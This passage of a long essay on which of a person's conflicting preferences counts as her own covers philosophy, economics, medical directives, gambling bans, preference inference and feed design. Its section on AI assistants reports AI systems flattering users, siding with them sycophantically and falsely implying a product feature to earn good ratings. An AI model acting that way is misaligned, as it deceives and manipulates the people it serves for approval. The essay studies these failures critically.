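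Patients' descriptions can't show this either, however vivid they are. Some IFS practitioners also report meeting "unattached burdens", which McAllen says others call demons. Schwartz wrote the foreword to a book about them. People who find demons by looking inward are using much the same method as people who find exiles.

Researchers could test how far such descriptions depend on suggestion. Two therapists could interview the same patient separately and see whether they find the same parts with the same aims. Researchers could also falsely tell volunteers that a questionnaire had revealed a part that fears being late. If the volunteers described this part in as much detail as their other parts, a detailed description would be weak evidence that a part exists.

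The learned reactions Sotala describes are easier to test. After reading a harsh school report, the accountant should want to recheck his figures, and later to drink, more than after reading something equally unpleasant about a stranger's illness. After unburdening, the school report should no longer have this effect, but unrelated worries should affect him as before. That would be good evidence that the memory is linked to the drinking, but it would not show that a part of him holds preferences.

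To count as a self, the drinking part would have to do better on the tests of a self. For example, it might buy wine in the morning, when the accountant sincerely means to stay sober, or hide bottles that he can find only when the therapist addresses the drinking part. None of the trials looked for such behavior. Until someone finds it, a part's answer is best treated as the whole person's guess about what he needs. The accountant guesses that he drinks to avoid feeling worthless, and he can check this by seeing whether he drinks less on evenings when a friend visits.

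An assistant could use the same approach with the woman and her feed. It might ask what she is afraid of missing when she wants the feed open at 11.30. If she says she feels left out, it could suggest ringing a friend at eight, then see whether she still asks for the feed that night.

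## Tests of which preference is a person's own, in philosophy, economics and medicine

Even after listening to the part of a man that wants a drink, we still have to decide whether to give him one. The man described earlier had been sober for two years when he walked past his old bar, went in and got drunk. Philosophers and economists have proposed several tests of whether he really wanted the drink. Doctors, judges and bookmakers face similar cases and have had to act without an agreed test.

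### Wanting to want something

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed the best-known test in 1971. A man who wants both to drink and to stay sober has two first-order desires. He may also have a second-order desire, which is a desire about which desires to have or act on. If he wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him, Frankfurt calls this a second-order volition. Someone curious about addiction might want to feel a craving for heroin without wanting to give in to it, which is a second-order desire but not a volition.

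If the man in the bar wanted his wish for sobriety to win but the craving won anyway, he is what Frankfurt calls an unwilling addict. According to course notes from Pomona College, Frankfurt thought such a person could meaningfully say that what moved him was "a force other than his own". A willing addict wants the craving to win. *Frankfurt's Theory*, from Texas A&M University–Corpus Christi, explains that he would do whatever was necessary to get the craving back if it faded. Frankfurt calls a third type a "wanton", who has both desires but no preference about which of them wins. All three would order the same whisky, so an observer could not tell from the order which type each man was.

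Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, asked why the second-order desire should have any special authority. It is only another desire, so adding it to the conflict doesn't settle which desire should win. The man may want his sober side to prevail and not much care whether that wish is satisfied. He may also have a third-order wish to stop being so hard on himself. Frankfurt's answer was that the series stops when a person commits himself decisively to one desire. Watson found this arbitrary. If commitment is what counts, the man can simply commit himself to staying sober, and the higher-order desires are unnecessary.

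### What a person values

Watson's own test separates valuing from desiring. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face while seeing nothing at all in favour of doing it. For Watson, a person's values are the principles and aims he would say, in a cool and honest moment, make up a good and defensible life. A person acts freely to the extent that his values motivate him.

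Under Watson's test, a desire that comes from appetite can still be a person's own. Most people value eating when they are hungry and would be sorry to live on tasteless capsules, and they think so even just after lunch. But some desires change a person's judgement only while they last. In the bar, the man may sincerely think an evening's drinking is worth it, though he thought otherwise that morning and will again the next day. Watson would attribute this judgement to the craving. If the man calmly believes on ordinary sober mornings that one drunken night every two years is worth accepting for the sake of the rest, then his desire to drink is his own by this test.

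However, the judgments a person makes when calm may themselves be oppressive. Watson saw part of this problem. Someone may feel guilty about divorce because of his upbringing while seeing no reason to stay married, and Watson says that such guilt is no more a value than hunger is. A harder case is a gay man from a strict church who has come to believe what it taught him. Even when he is calmest, he says that his desire for a partner is sinful, and he wants not to have it. Under both Frankfurt's test and Watson's, the wish to be rid of the desire counts as his own and the desire does not.

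Watson's test also works only if the person has one set of values. He allows that people have conflicts they can't resolve, but he suspects that someone whose values are too deeply divided has no standpoint. If the man in the bar had two complete and stable views of how to live, the test would not determine which was his own.

### What a better-informed person would want

The gay man might change his mind if he met happy couples and read more widely. The philosopher James Griffin accordingly based welfare on ideal preferences. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim, 2016) describes these as the desires people would have if they were fully informed, clear-headed, unbiased and free from prejudice.

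This test gives a plausible answer if the man went into the bar expecting to have one drink and leave, even though he had stayed until closing time on every earlier visit. It helps less if he knew exactly how the evening would go.

The test can also give bad advice. A perfectly clear-headed version of the man would feel no craving, so he might want to spend the evening in the bar with his friends, drinking lemonade, but the actual man ought to stay away. Peter Railton fixed this problem in 1986 by asking what the informed self would want the actual self to do. But the informed self would need vivid knowledge of both the sober life and the drinking life, and nobody has shown that this knowledge would lead to a single verdict. People acting for the man will also be tempted to imagine an informed version of him who agrees with them.

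### Choices that never conflict

Economists prefer not to rely on an imaginary person's preferences. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) use only the choices people actually make or would make. They separate the options from the conditions of choice, such as the time of day, the order on a menu or the presence of a cue. Their rule ranks option x above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions.

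In the morning, the man would choose a sober evening over a drunken one. In the bar, he chooses the drunken one, so the rule ranks neither above the other. But if, drunk or sober, he never chooses to drive home when he could take a taxi, then by the rule the taxi is better for him. Someone following the rule would call him a taxi but would have no grounds for keeping him out of the bar.

The rule cannot rank options in a circle. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. Offered all three, the man would have to choose one, but he could not choose any of them, because each has another ranked above it.

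Bernheim and Rangel allow analysts to disregard some choices. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left and step in front of a car. This doesn't show that the visitors prefer being run over, because they hadn't noticed the traffic and choose differently when they do. Bernheim and Rangel would also ignore the choice the man made in the bar, for the reasons they gave in their work on addiction, and go by what he chose when he could commit himself in advance.

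Without evidence of such a mistake, the pattern of choices gives no reason to favour the earlier choice or the later one. Bernheim and Rangel observe that one person may trust the earlier choice because it is free of temptation, while another trusts the later one because people appreciate a reward properly only when it is close. Excluding some choices from the analysis can also favour one time over another without anyone noticing. Bernheim and Rangel show that if we count only decisions that fix a whole spending plan at once, the best plan for a person with beta-delta discounting is the one she prefers at the very first moment. Later selves can't choose what has already happened, so they can't contradict the first self's ranking of whole plans. Which plan counts as best therefore depends heavily on when the analysis begins.

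By 2016 Bernheim had become more doubtful that people have "true preferences". He thinks they weigh their experiences only when they need to decide something, and may do it differently each time. He also compared theories of multiple selves to the claim that everyone has a mild multiple personality disorder. He now counts a choice as mistaken only if the person misunderstands what it will lead to. Someone who picks a yellow box because she wrongly remembers that it contains bananas has made a mistake, but she has not if she knowingly picks pears, even if an economist would rather she ate apples. On this view, the man who expected to have one drink made a mistake, but the man who knew he would stay until closing may not have.

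### The rational agent inside

Many behavioural economists try to work out what a person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and complete self-control, and treat that as the person's real preference. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, call this purification. They argue that it relies on the idea of a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychologists have not found such an agent.

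Their main example is Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They also imagine SuperReasoner, who shares Joe's feelings but has perfect knowledge, reasoning and willpower. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his arteries. He may still be unable to decide from these facts whether the enjoyment or his health matters more, and he makes no error of reasoning if he takes whichever food is in front. In that case, purifying Joe's choices reveals no hidden preference for fruit.

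Some choices are clearly errors. A household that pays more than it needs to for identical electricity has presumably misread the tariffs. But in one experiment, students who had been given a mug wanted a median of $7.12 to part with it, while those choosing between a mug and cash valued it at $3.12. It is hard to say which figure is the mistake. If one person gave both answers, Bernheim would say only that the mug is worth something between the two to that person.

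The demand for complete self-control is hard to apply to the man in the bar. Self-control means acting on one preference in spite of another, and even a miser who refuses himself a holiday has plenty of it. So we have to know which of the man's preferences should be in control before we can say what complete self-control would lead him to do.

Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, defends purification by appealing to structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together rather than how she reasons. An adviser could then look for a consistent set of preferences without supposing that a rational agent inside the person already holds it. This answers the objection about psychology, though several consistent sets may fit one person equally well. Infante and colleagues accept a modest version of purification, in which a doctor treating an unconscious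 patient may have to reconcile the patient's conflicting earlier answers to reach a decision, provided she doesn't claim to have discovered what the patient secretly wanted.

Robert Sugden proposes protecting people's opportunities instead of looking for the right preference. He argues that more opportunity is in a person's interest whether or not her choices are consistent. Sugden (2010), in *Opportunity as Mutual Advantage*, treats people as responsible rather than rational agents, so the man in the bar is free to drink and is responsible for that choice. *Taking psychology seriously* calls Sugden's approach a step in the right direction but argues that it takes too little account of psychology. Sugden's approach is also a poor fit for people who want fewer options. If the man asks the barman never to serve him again, a barman who wants to preserve his opportunities has reason to ignore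 the request.

### Directives for a future illness

Psychiatrists meet more serious requests of this kind. In a self-binding directive, or Ulysses contract, a patient agrees in advance to admission and treatment during a future crisis, even if she refuses at the time. The name comes from Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely. Such directives suit bipolar disorder because its severe episodes come and go, so a patient who has recovered from several can compare what she wanted during each with what she thought of it later.

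Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, analysed written answers from 565 people diagnosed with bipolar disorder. Of these, 82% supported self-binding directives and 12% rejected them. Among supporters, 89% said that illness distorts their thinking. One wrote, "It is my well views and opinions that should be acted upon." Among opponents, 40% thought their views when unwell were valid, and about half worried about how a directive would work in practice. Of the supporters, 36% had been detained at least once, compared with 25% of opponents, so people who had been detained were not obviously more hostile to directives.

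The survey probably overstates support. Only 5.6% of the people on a charity's mailing list completed it, and they were first told that some people think a self-binding statement is a good idea. They were then asked whether doctors should respect a care plan that the patient no longer agrees with, with no mention of force. Still, the answers make it hard to maintain that compulsory treatment always goes against what patients want, a view close to that of the United Nations committee on disability rights.

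Timing is the main practical problem. A directive helps most early in an episode, before the patient has emptied her bank account or tried to kill herself. At that stage she may still have capacity, meaning that she can understand and weigh a decision about treatment. If doctors wait until she has clearly lost capacity, they can often treat her without a directive.

England and Wales have strengthened advance choices without making them binding in this way. The Mental Health Act 2025 became law on 18 December 2025, according to the Royal College of Psychiatrists' *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026). Health services will have to help people write advance choice documents. NHS Providers explains that clinicians must "have regard" to these documents and give a reason for not following one. For some treatments, doctors who want to override a detained patient's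 refusal will need a compelling reason and the involvement of a second, independent doctor, according to Kennedys' *The UK Mental Health Act 2025*. This applies to valid advance refusals and to refusals by patients who have capacity now. Clinicians only have to consider a request to be treated by force. Camden Council expects no substantial changes in practice before 2027, according to its *Guidance and resources about the Mental Health Act 2025*.

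### Dementia

A patient with bipolar disorder usually recovers and can say whether the directive was right. A patient with advanced dementia never will.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he knew. She repeatedly painted the same picture and enjoyed peanut butter sandwiches. Dworkin asked what doctors should do if, years earlier, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness she developed after the onset of dementia. He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life as a whole a success. Dworkin argued that Margo still has critical interests, although she can no longer form views about them, and that her earlier decision should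 stand even if she is content and would die of pneumonia without treatment.

The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied in 1995 that most people don't plan their lives as a story that a pleasant dementia would spoil. She added that people sign advance directives without knowing what dementia will be like for them, and can't revise them once they find out. She thought doctors should give more weight to the patient in front of them. She also used Parfit's point that a later self may be only weakly connected to the earlier one, which would give the earlier self less claim to decide.

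Agnieszka Jaworska objected in 1999 that both of them underestimated many patients. Someone who can't plan her week may still value being useful or looking after her family, and feel it would be wrong to give this up. That is close to Watson's notion of valuing. If Jaworska is right, a patient in the middle stages of dementia may have present values, as well as present pleasures, that compete with the directive.

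Dutch courts ruled on the euthanasia of a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease. She had written in a directive that she wanted euthanasia rather than life in a nursing home, but in a later version she wrote that it should happen when she herself thought the time was right. In the nursing home she sometimes said that she wanted to die and sometimes that it was too soon. In 2016 her doctor put a sedative in her coffee without telling her. The woman moved to get up while the doctor was giving her the lethal drugs, and her family held her down.

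Prosecutors charged the doctor with murder, and a court acquitted her in 2019. In April 2020 the Dutch Supreme Court left the acquittal in place. It held that a doctor may act on a written request from a patient who can no longer express her wishes, and may interpret an unclear directive using everything known about her. The patient must also be suffering unbearably, and her present behaviour may be a reason not to carry out the request. By this standard a doctor could not have ended Margo's life, whatever she had signed, because she was happy.

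The ruling leaves doctors with the difficult task of judging whether a patient who says "not yet" is expressing a wish about her death or no longer understands the question. Secretly sedating the patient in this case also removed a chance to find out, since she might have refused the coffee if she had known it contained a sedative.

### Gambling bans

Gamblers who exclude themselves are usually competent when they sign up and still competent when they want to bet again. In Britain, the Gamstop scheme lets people bar themselves from all licensed gambling websites for six months, a year or five years, and they can't cancel early. When the period ends, the ban continues until they ask for its removal and wait another 24 hours.

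One bookmaker's promise to refuse a gambler's bets may not be enough to protect him. In England, Graham Calvert, a greyhound trainer, asked William Hill to bar him from telephone betting for six months. The firm agreed but let him keep betting, and he lost about £2 million. In 2008 the High Court found that William Hill had failed in a duty it had taken on, but awarded him nothing because he would probably have ruined himself with another bookmaker.

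The evidence that self-exclusion bans work is weaker than their popularity suggests. Robert Ladouceur and colleagues followed 161 self-excluded gamblers in Quebec and found that their urge to gamble fell, but the study had no comparison group. People tend to sign up after a disastrous loss, when many would cut back even without a ban.

### When the earlier choice prevails

| Situation | Whose choice usually prevails | Main safeguards |
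|---|---|---|
| A patient with capacity refuses ordinary treatment | The present self's | An assessment of capacity if there is doubt |
| A patient in a manic episode refuses treatment she requested earlier | The earlier self's, where the law allows self-binding | Capacity when signing, agreed warning signs, outside review |
| A patient with dementia has refused life-saving treatment in advance (England and Wales) | The earlier self's | A signed and witnessed document, which fails if she later acts clearly against it while she has capacity |
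| A patient with dementia has requested euthanasia in advance (Netherlands) | The earlier self's, but only if the present patient is suffering unbearably | Independent medical advice, attention to signs of objection |
| A gambler has excluded himself | The earlier self's, for a fixed period | A minimum term, then a waiting period |

None of these rules requires anyone to identify the authentic self. In medicine, a patient's present choice normally prevails if she can understand and weigh it, however much it conflicts with her second-order desires or values. A man with capacity may refuse treatment for his drinking even if he agrees that he needs it. An earlier choice gains authority when the later one seems to rest on a failure of understanding, and Bernheim would set a choice aside on roughly the same ground.

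Gambling is the exception, because the later self fully understands what he is asking for. The earlier choice can still prevail because a bookmaker only has to refuse a bet, whereas Schelling's weight-loss resort would have to lock somebody in. The more force it takes to carry out an earlier choice, the more evidence the law requires first. A gambler can also bet again next year, but euthanasia is irreversible, so the doctor has to look for objections even from a patient who no longer remembers what she signed.

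By these standards, the woman's request to lock her feed at nine is most like a gambling ban. She has capacity at 11.30, but the assistant only has to withhold a service, and the lock ends in the morning. An evening of scrolling is unlikely to ruin her, though, so in that respect the case for holding her to the lock is weaker than the case for holding a gambler to a ban.

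## What behaviour on platforms and with AI assistants reveals about a user

A bookmaker knows what a self-excluded gambler wanted, because the gambler signed up for the ban. The designers of most social media feeds have no such explicit request, so they try to infer what a user wants from records of what the user watched and for how long. Computer scientists call the general problem inverse reinforcement learning, which means inferring someone's goals from their behaviour.

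The usual method of inferring preferences from behaviour assumes that people choose what is best for them, apart from random slips. But someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit is not slipping at random, so a program using this method would infer that he wants to smoke. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes a program that allows for hyperbolic discounting, tested on imaginary people walking to a meal. Alice takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and ends up eating doughnuts. Beth has similar tastes but knows she would give in, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

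We can learn more about Alice's tastes from her route than from her meal. She was walking towards a café when she stopped at a shop on the way and ate a doughnut. Suppose a doughnut is worth 6 to her, and she divides the value of anything D steps away by 1 + D. When she set out, the café was eight steps away, the doughnut shop on her route was six, and another branch of the shop was five. If the café were worth less than 9 to her, she would have gone straight to the nearer branch. If it were worth more than 18, she would have walked past the doughnuts, because by then the café was only two steps away. She did neither, so the café is worth between 9 and 18 to her, which is more than the doughnut.

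In another test, the program observed someone who ate doughnuts twice and reached the café once. It estimated a 59% probability that she preferred the café, while a program that ignored time inconsistency inferred that she preferred doughnuts. When Evans and colleagues asked 120 people to explain walks like Alice's and Beth's, the participants also favoured temptation, but they had already seen two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the café. The program's answer also depends on its designers' decision to define a person's preference as whatever is worth more to her before discounting, which gives the planner's preferences priority over the doer's.

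### Separating goals from mistakes

Some decision of this kind is unavoidable, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved. They describe a person by two things: a reward function, which gives the value of each action to her, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the behaviour. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The woman's requests therefore have at least these four explanations:

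| Reading | What she values | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | A locked feed at nine and an open one at 11.30 | She takes the best option |
| Anti-rational | An open feed at nine and a locked one at 11.30 | She takes the worst option |
| Indifferent | Neither | She follows a fixed routine |
| Tempted | A locked feed at both times | She takes the best option at nine and gives in at 11.30 |

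All four readings predict the same requests, so watching her for longer would not show which is right. But on the rational reading, the assistant should do what she asks each time, while on the anti-rational reading it should do the opposite. On the indifferent reading it doesn't matter what the assistant does, and on the last reading it should keep the feed locked.

Choosing the simplest explanation that fits, as scientists often do, doesn't solve the problem. The first three readings are hardly longer than a description of her behaviour. The fourth is more complicated, because it has to specify both what she wants and when she fails to pursue it. Anyone who has written it out can also reverse it by putting a minus sign in front of both the values and the planner, which leaves the behaviour unchanged. This argument about simplicity is partly informal, since the length of a description depends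 on the programming language.

The theorem also applies to asking the woman what she wants, because her answer is more behaviour. The assistant has to assume that people usually mean what they say. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people share such assumptions, since people often agree about who is being irrational. Designers could build these assumptions into an AI system, which would rule out the anti-rational and indifferent readings that nobody believes. The assumptions would not settle whether the woman is rational or tempted at 11.30, because people who know exactly what she did can disagree about that.

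Even knowing exactly how someone discounts the future may not be enough to infer their preferences from their behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2025) give an example in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*. A person can join a gym, exercise and later enjoy the benefit, or go home at any point. Joining is worth −1 to her, exercising −16 and the benefit 30, and she divides the value of anything t steps away by 1 + t. At the start, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. Once she is a member, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. If she is naive, meaning she doesn't foresee this change, she joins and then goes home.

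Now suppose a second person gains 1 from joining because she likes to think of herself as a member. She would lose 1 by exercising and get no later benefit, so she also joins and goes home. At each step the two people prefer what they do by the same margin, so they would even make random slips equally often. But a friend who counted present and future equally would urge the first person to exercise, since exercising would gain her 14 overall, and would leave the second person alone.

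Skalse and Abate prove that almost any setting leaves this kind of ambiguity when people discount hyperbolically. But their theorems concern one setting at a time, and a new choice can distinguish the two gym members. If the gym offered a free contract that obliged members to exercise, the first person would have no reason to refuse it when she joined, because she expects to exercise anyway. The second would turn it down. Offering people ways to bind themselves can therefore reveal wants that their everyday behaviour does not, though the new choice will leave ambiguities of its own.

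### A feed and a user with two systems

The behaviour that platforms record most easily may come from the impulsive side of a user. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues applied the distinction between fast, impulsive thinking and slow, reflective thinking to social media. In their model, a user decides reflectively whether to open the feed, then decides impulsively after each item whether to continue. A user with a one-in-ten chance of stopping after each item will see ten items on average, however little the user benefits from them.

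*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines what it would take for such a user to retrain her feed. In the paper's model, her reflective system determines whether she engages with each recommendation, and her impulsive system determines for how long. The algorithm recommends whatever it predicts will keep users engaged longest.

Suppose celebrity clips hold the woman's attention for 10 minutes and are worth 6 to her, while posts from friends hold it for 4 minutes and are worth 8. If she engages with both, the algorithm will show her clips. She can teach it otherwise by refusing a clip, which costs her 6 now and gains her 2 on every later occasion. If she values each occasion at γ times the one before, refusing is worthwhile only if γ is above 6/8, or 0.75. Shirali converts this into a horizon of 1/(1 − γ), so she has to look more than 4 recommendations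 ahead. In general, the horizon must exceed

r(friends) / (r(friends) − r(clips)),

where r is what an item is worth to her. If the clips were worth 7, she would have to look more than 8 recommendations ahead. Retraining the feed therefore takes the most foresight when she has least to gain from it. If she doesn't look far enough ahead, she will accept every clip, and the algorithm will treat her like someone who likes clips best.

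A button for showing disinterest would help, even if pressing it were a slight nuisance that reduced her payoff by 0.4. Since the click shows the algorithm what she prefers, she no longer has to refuse every clip to do so. She can accept up to 40% of them, because 40% of 10 minutes is the 4 minutes that a friend's post would hold her. If she accepts 40%, she gets 0.4 × 6 − 0.4 = 2 on average on the first occasion, compared with 0 if she refused every clip. The horizon she needs falls from 4 to 3.

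She only faces this problem if enough other users prefer clips. Otherwise, the algorithm would show her posts from friends without this sacrifice. Shirali also assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm already knows how each type of user behaves. Both are strong assumptions. However, the model allows a person to want different things in different sessions. Someone may want calm music while working and a favourite singer in the evening, so content that distracts her in one session can be what she wants in another.

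### Evidence from people using platforms

Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and Lena Song let people set limits on their future smartphone use that they could not easily override. According to Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, 78% of participants set binding limits and were still using them in the last weeks of the 12-week experiment, although nobody paid them to. Screen time fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%. People kept their limits for weeks, so they were probably not just going along with the experimenters. But they kept about five-sixths of their screen time, so it would be a mistake to treat all their phone use as a failure of self-control. Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems account for 31% of social media use.

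Time spent on a single item is even harder to interpret. Brown imagines someone who skips one video and watches the next for twelve seconds. He may enjoy such videos, or this one may only have caught his eye. He may think both videos are a waste of time and want something else, or he may have watched the second because he hated it. Perhaps he wasn't watching, because his spouse had started talking to him. A platform that records only the twelve seconds cannot distinguish between these cases.

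Brown argues that feeds built on such signals frustrate people's second-order desires. Someone may click on gossip and wish he didn't. Asking users what they want to see would help, but their answers aren't always a better guide than their behaviour. Brown describes the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised she was bisexual after Netflix kept recommending series with lesbian storylines and Spotify suggested a playlist it called "sapphic". The gay man from a strict church, who sincerely wants to be rid of his desire for a partner, might learn something similar from his feed. But an unexplained recommendation can mislead people about themselves, because it may reflect what their neighbours watch.

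A few researchers have tested feeds that follow what people say they want. In 2023, Poruz Khambatta and colleagues gave some of their 6,488 participants recommendations based on what they would ideally choose, and others recommendations based on what they actually chose. The recommendations based on ideals attracted somewhat fewer clicks, but people who received them felt better off, thought they had spent their time better, and were willing to pay more for the service. These responses may partly reflect a desire to be consistent, since people who have just described their ideals may not like to admit that recommendations based on them were dull.

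In a 2025 study of Twitter, Smitha Milli and colleagues found that users did not prefer the political posts that the platform's engagement-based ranking chose for them. Those posts were angrier and more hostile to the other side. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the hostility but may have shown people more of what their own side thinks, so a feed that satisfies its readers can still make them worse informed.

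Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, argues that better prediction can't solve the problem, since platforms already predict behaviour very well. Quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and more predictable than considered judgements, so an algorithm trained on behaviour mostly learns about reactions. Its recommendations then shape the behaviour it learns from next. Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment, in which people could see which songs earlier visitors had downloaded. A few songs became hits, but the hits varied widely between otherwise identical groups, and a song's quality did not predict its success well. A download therefore partly reflected what other people had downloaded.

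Lerman's account is plausible, but it is an argument about mechanisms and does not measure how much of a typical feed goes against its users' considered wishes. Lerman also tends to treat the reflective judgement as the real preference, which people who side with the woman at 11.30 would dispute.

### Approval of AI assistants, now and later

Developers train AI assistants partly on users' ratings. People rate an answer before they know how it will turn out, so ratings can be a poor guide to what they want, even though they are more deliberate than viewing time. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) describes two experiments in which people considered personal conflicts with an AI system's help. Those who got sycophantic answers, which took their side, rated them about 9% higher in quality than other participants rated more balanced answers. They also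 became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), a several-week study of users, found that most people chose a sycophantic assistant over a more balanced one. They chose it because the conversation was easy and made them feel understood, not because they thought its advice was better. Someone who has had a terrible day may reasonably prefer feeling understood to getting good advice. That preference becomes a problem if she later needs the advice, or if talking to her friends begins to seem like hard work by comparison.

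*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports that an ordinary assistant was already quite sycophantic without being told to be, and that making it more sycophantic did not necessarily make users like it better. The assistants users approved of could also differ from those that stayed accurate when users pushed back. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter people. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

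None of this shows what users would say about the same answer later. A shopping assistant can earn a good rating by falsely implying that a television has a feature the customer needs, because the customer finds out only after buying it. In 2025, Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tried to train assistants on later judgements by simulating what would happen after each conversation and collecting the rating afterwards. In a study with human users, these assistants helped people reach their goals more often, and satisfied them more, than assistants trained on immediate ratings. The method works well for televisions, where the customer soon discovers the truth, but it would be much harder to simulate how someone will feel in five years about having left her husband.

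The best evidence from real conversations comes from Mrinank Sharma and colleagues (2026), who used an AI system to analyse about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude. They looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by writing a message to a partner that the user then sends unchanged. Severe cases occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Users rated conversations with this potential more favourably than other conversations. Their ratings were lower than usual when there were signs that they had acted on Claude's judgements or sent its messages, which they sometimes regretted. But users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs and acted on them still gave high ratings.

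That last group shows the limits of hindsight. People can't regret a mistake until they notice it. Regret can also be misplaced, as when someone takes sensible advice and is unlucky. A later rating, like the woman's judgement at breakfast, is most useful when the person knows what happened.

### Developers' rules and cases on addictive design

Some developers have published rules that address this conflict. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude warns that technology can easily serve people's short-term interests at the expense of their long-term ones. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom we return to because they do us good and not out of compulsion. Relying on Claude is acceptable if the user would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, but someone who has said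 she wants to improve should get a different kind of help. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that its goal was to help people use their attention well rather than to hold it, and it added reminders to take a break during long sessions.

These rules rule out time spent as a measure of success but are less clear about what should replace it. The preferences a user would endorse on reflection are close to informed preferences, and designers too may be tempted to imagine a user who agrees with them. Both companies also tell their models to respect people's choices, which is the other half of the woman's problem.

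American juries have treated the matter as a question of harm. On 25 March 2026, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026), a Los Angeles jury found that Meta and YouTube had harmed a young user who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. A verdict in another case, in New Mexico, had come the day before. In June a judge refused to overturn the Los Angeles verdict, which was for $6 million according to Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*. Meta appealed in July, as AP (2026) reported, and YouTube appealed within days.

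Other cases have left the law unresolved. Constantin (2026), in *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, describes a Florida teenager who dropped his case against Meta days before trial, after YouTube, TikTok and Snap had settled. Jury selection began in October for a trial of Meta and Snap in which the plaintiffs blame features such as endless scrolling.

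Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects that the science of social media addiction is contested and that plaintiffs' lawyers have relabelled editorial decisions as product defects. The second objection is stronger against complaints about what a feed shows than against complaints about a feed that never ends. A jury does not have to decide which of a user's preferences was really hers in either case, because it can find that a design harmed a child whatever the child wanted.

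In February 2026, the European Commission issued a preliminary finding that TikTok's endless scroll could put users into what it called "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). A later preliminary finding, on 6 November, concerned the "For You" feed. Officials described it as the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*). TikTok rejects both findings. Neither is final, and the company could be fined up to 6% of its annual revenue.

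*EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026) reports that the European Commission wants TikTok to stop relying on viewing time and give more weight to users' "explicit preferences". TikTok already has a "not interested" button, much like the one in Shirali's model, but the Commission considers it ineffective at reducing how often harmful videos appear. The button works in the model because the algorithm responds fully to every click, whereas on a real platform the company decides how much a click counts.

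If TikTok made these changes, a user who stares at videos about extreme dieting but wishes he didn't could get rid of them by asking. But a user who has never thought to ask for a certain kind of video, as perhaps House had not, would be less likely to come across it.

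## What an AI would serve if a person is made of parts

The European Commission wants TikTok to follow its users' explicit preferences, but that would not help with a user who explicitly asks for opposite things on the same evening. If she is made of parts that want different things, "what she wants" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how to combine the parts' preferences. Several AI researchers have tried to work out how to do this.

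### A committee in which everyone has a veto

The AI safety researcher John Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, imagines a two-member committee that changes its pizza only if neither member objects. One member cares only about having pepperoni and the other only about having mushrooms. They start with plain cheese. If they are offered pepperoni, they accept, because one member gains and the other loses nothing. They then refuse to swap the pepperoni for mushroom. If the mushroom offer comes first, they accept it and then refuse to swap it for pepperoni. So the pizza they end up with depends on the order of the offers.

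The committee is not indifferent between the two toppings. An indifferent diner would swap either one for the other if someone paid her a penny, but this committee would refuse both swaps. No ordinary utility function describes such choices. Wentworth argued that a committee whose members have vetoes can always describe them, provided that the options are finite and the preferences are never circular. He took this as theoretical support for the idea that people have subagents. But the result only provides a way to describe choices and, like the translation between one self with temptations and two selves, cannot show that the members exist.

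Wentworth later changed his mind about these committees. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), which he wrote with a colleague, argues that the members would do better to trade away some of their vetoes. Suppose two diners share a pizza and value the toppings like this:

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner who likes anchovies | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Diner who dislikes anchovies | 2 | 1 | 3 |

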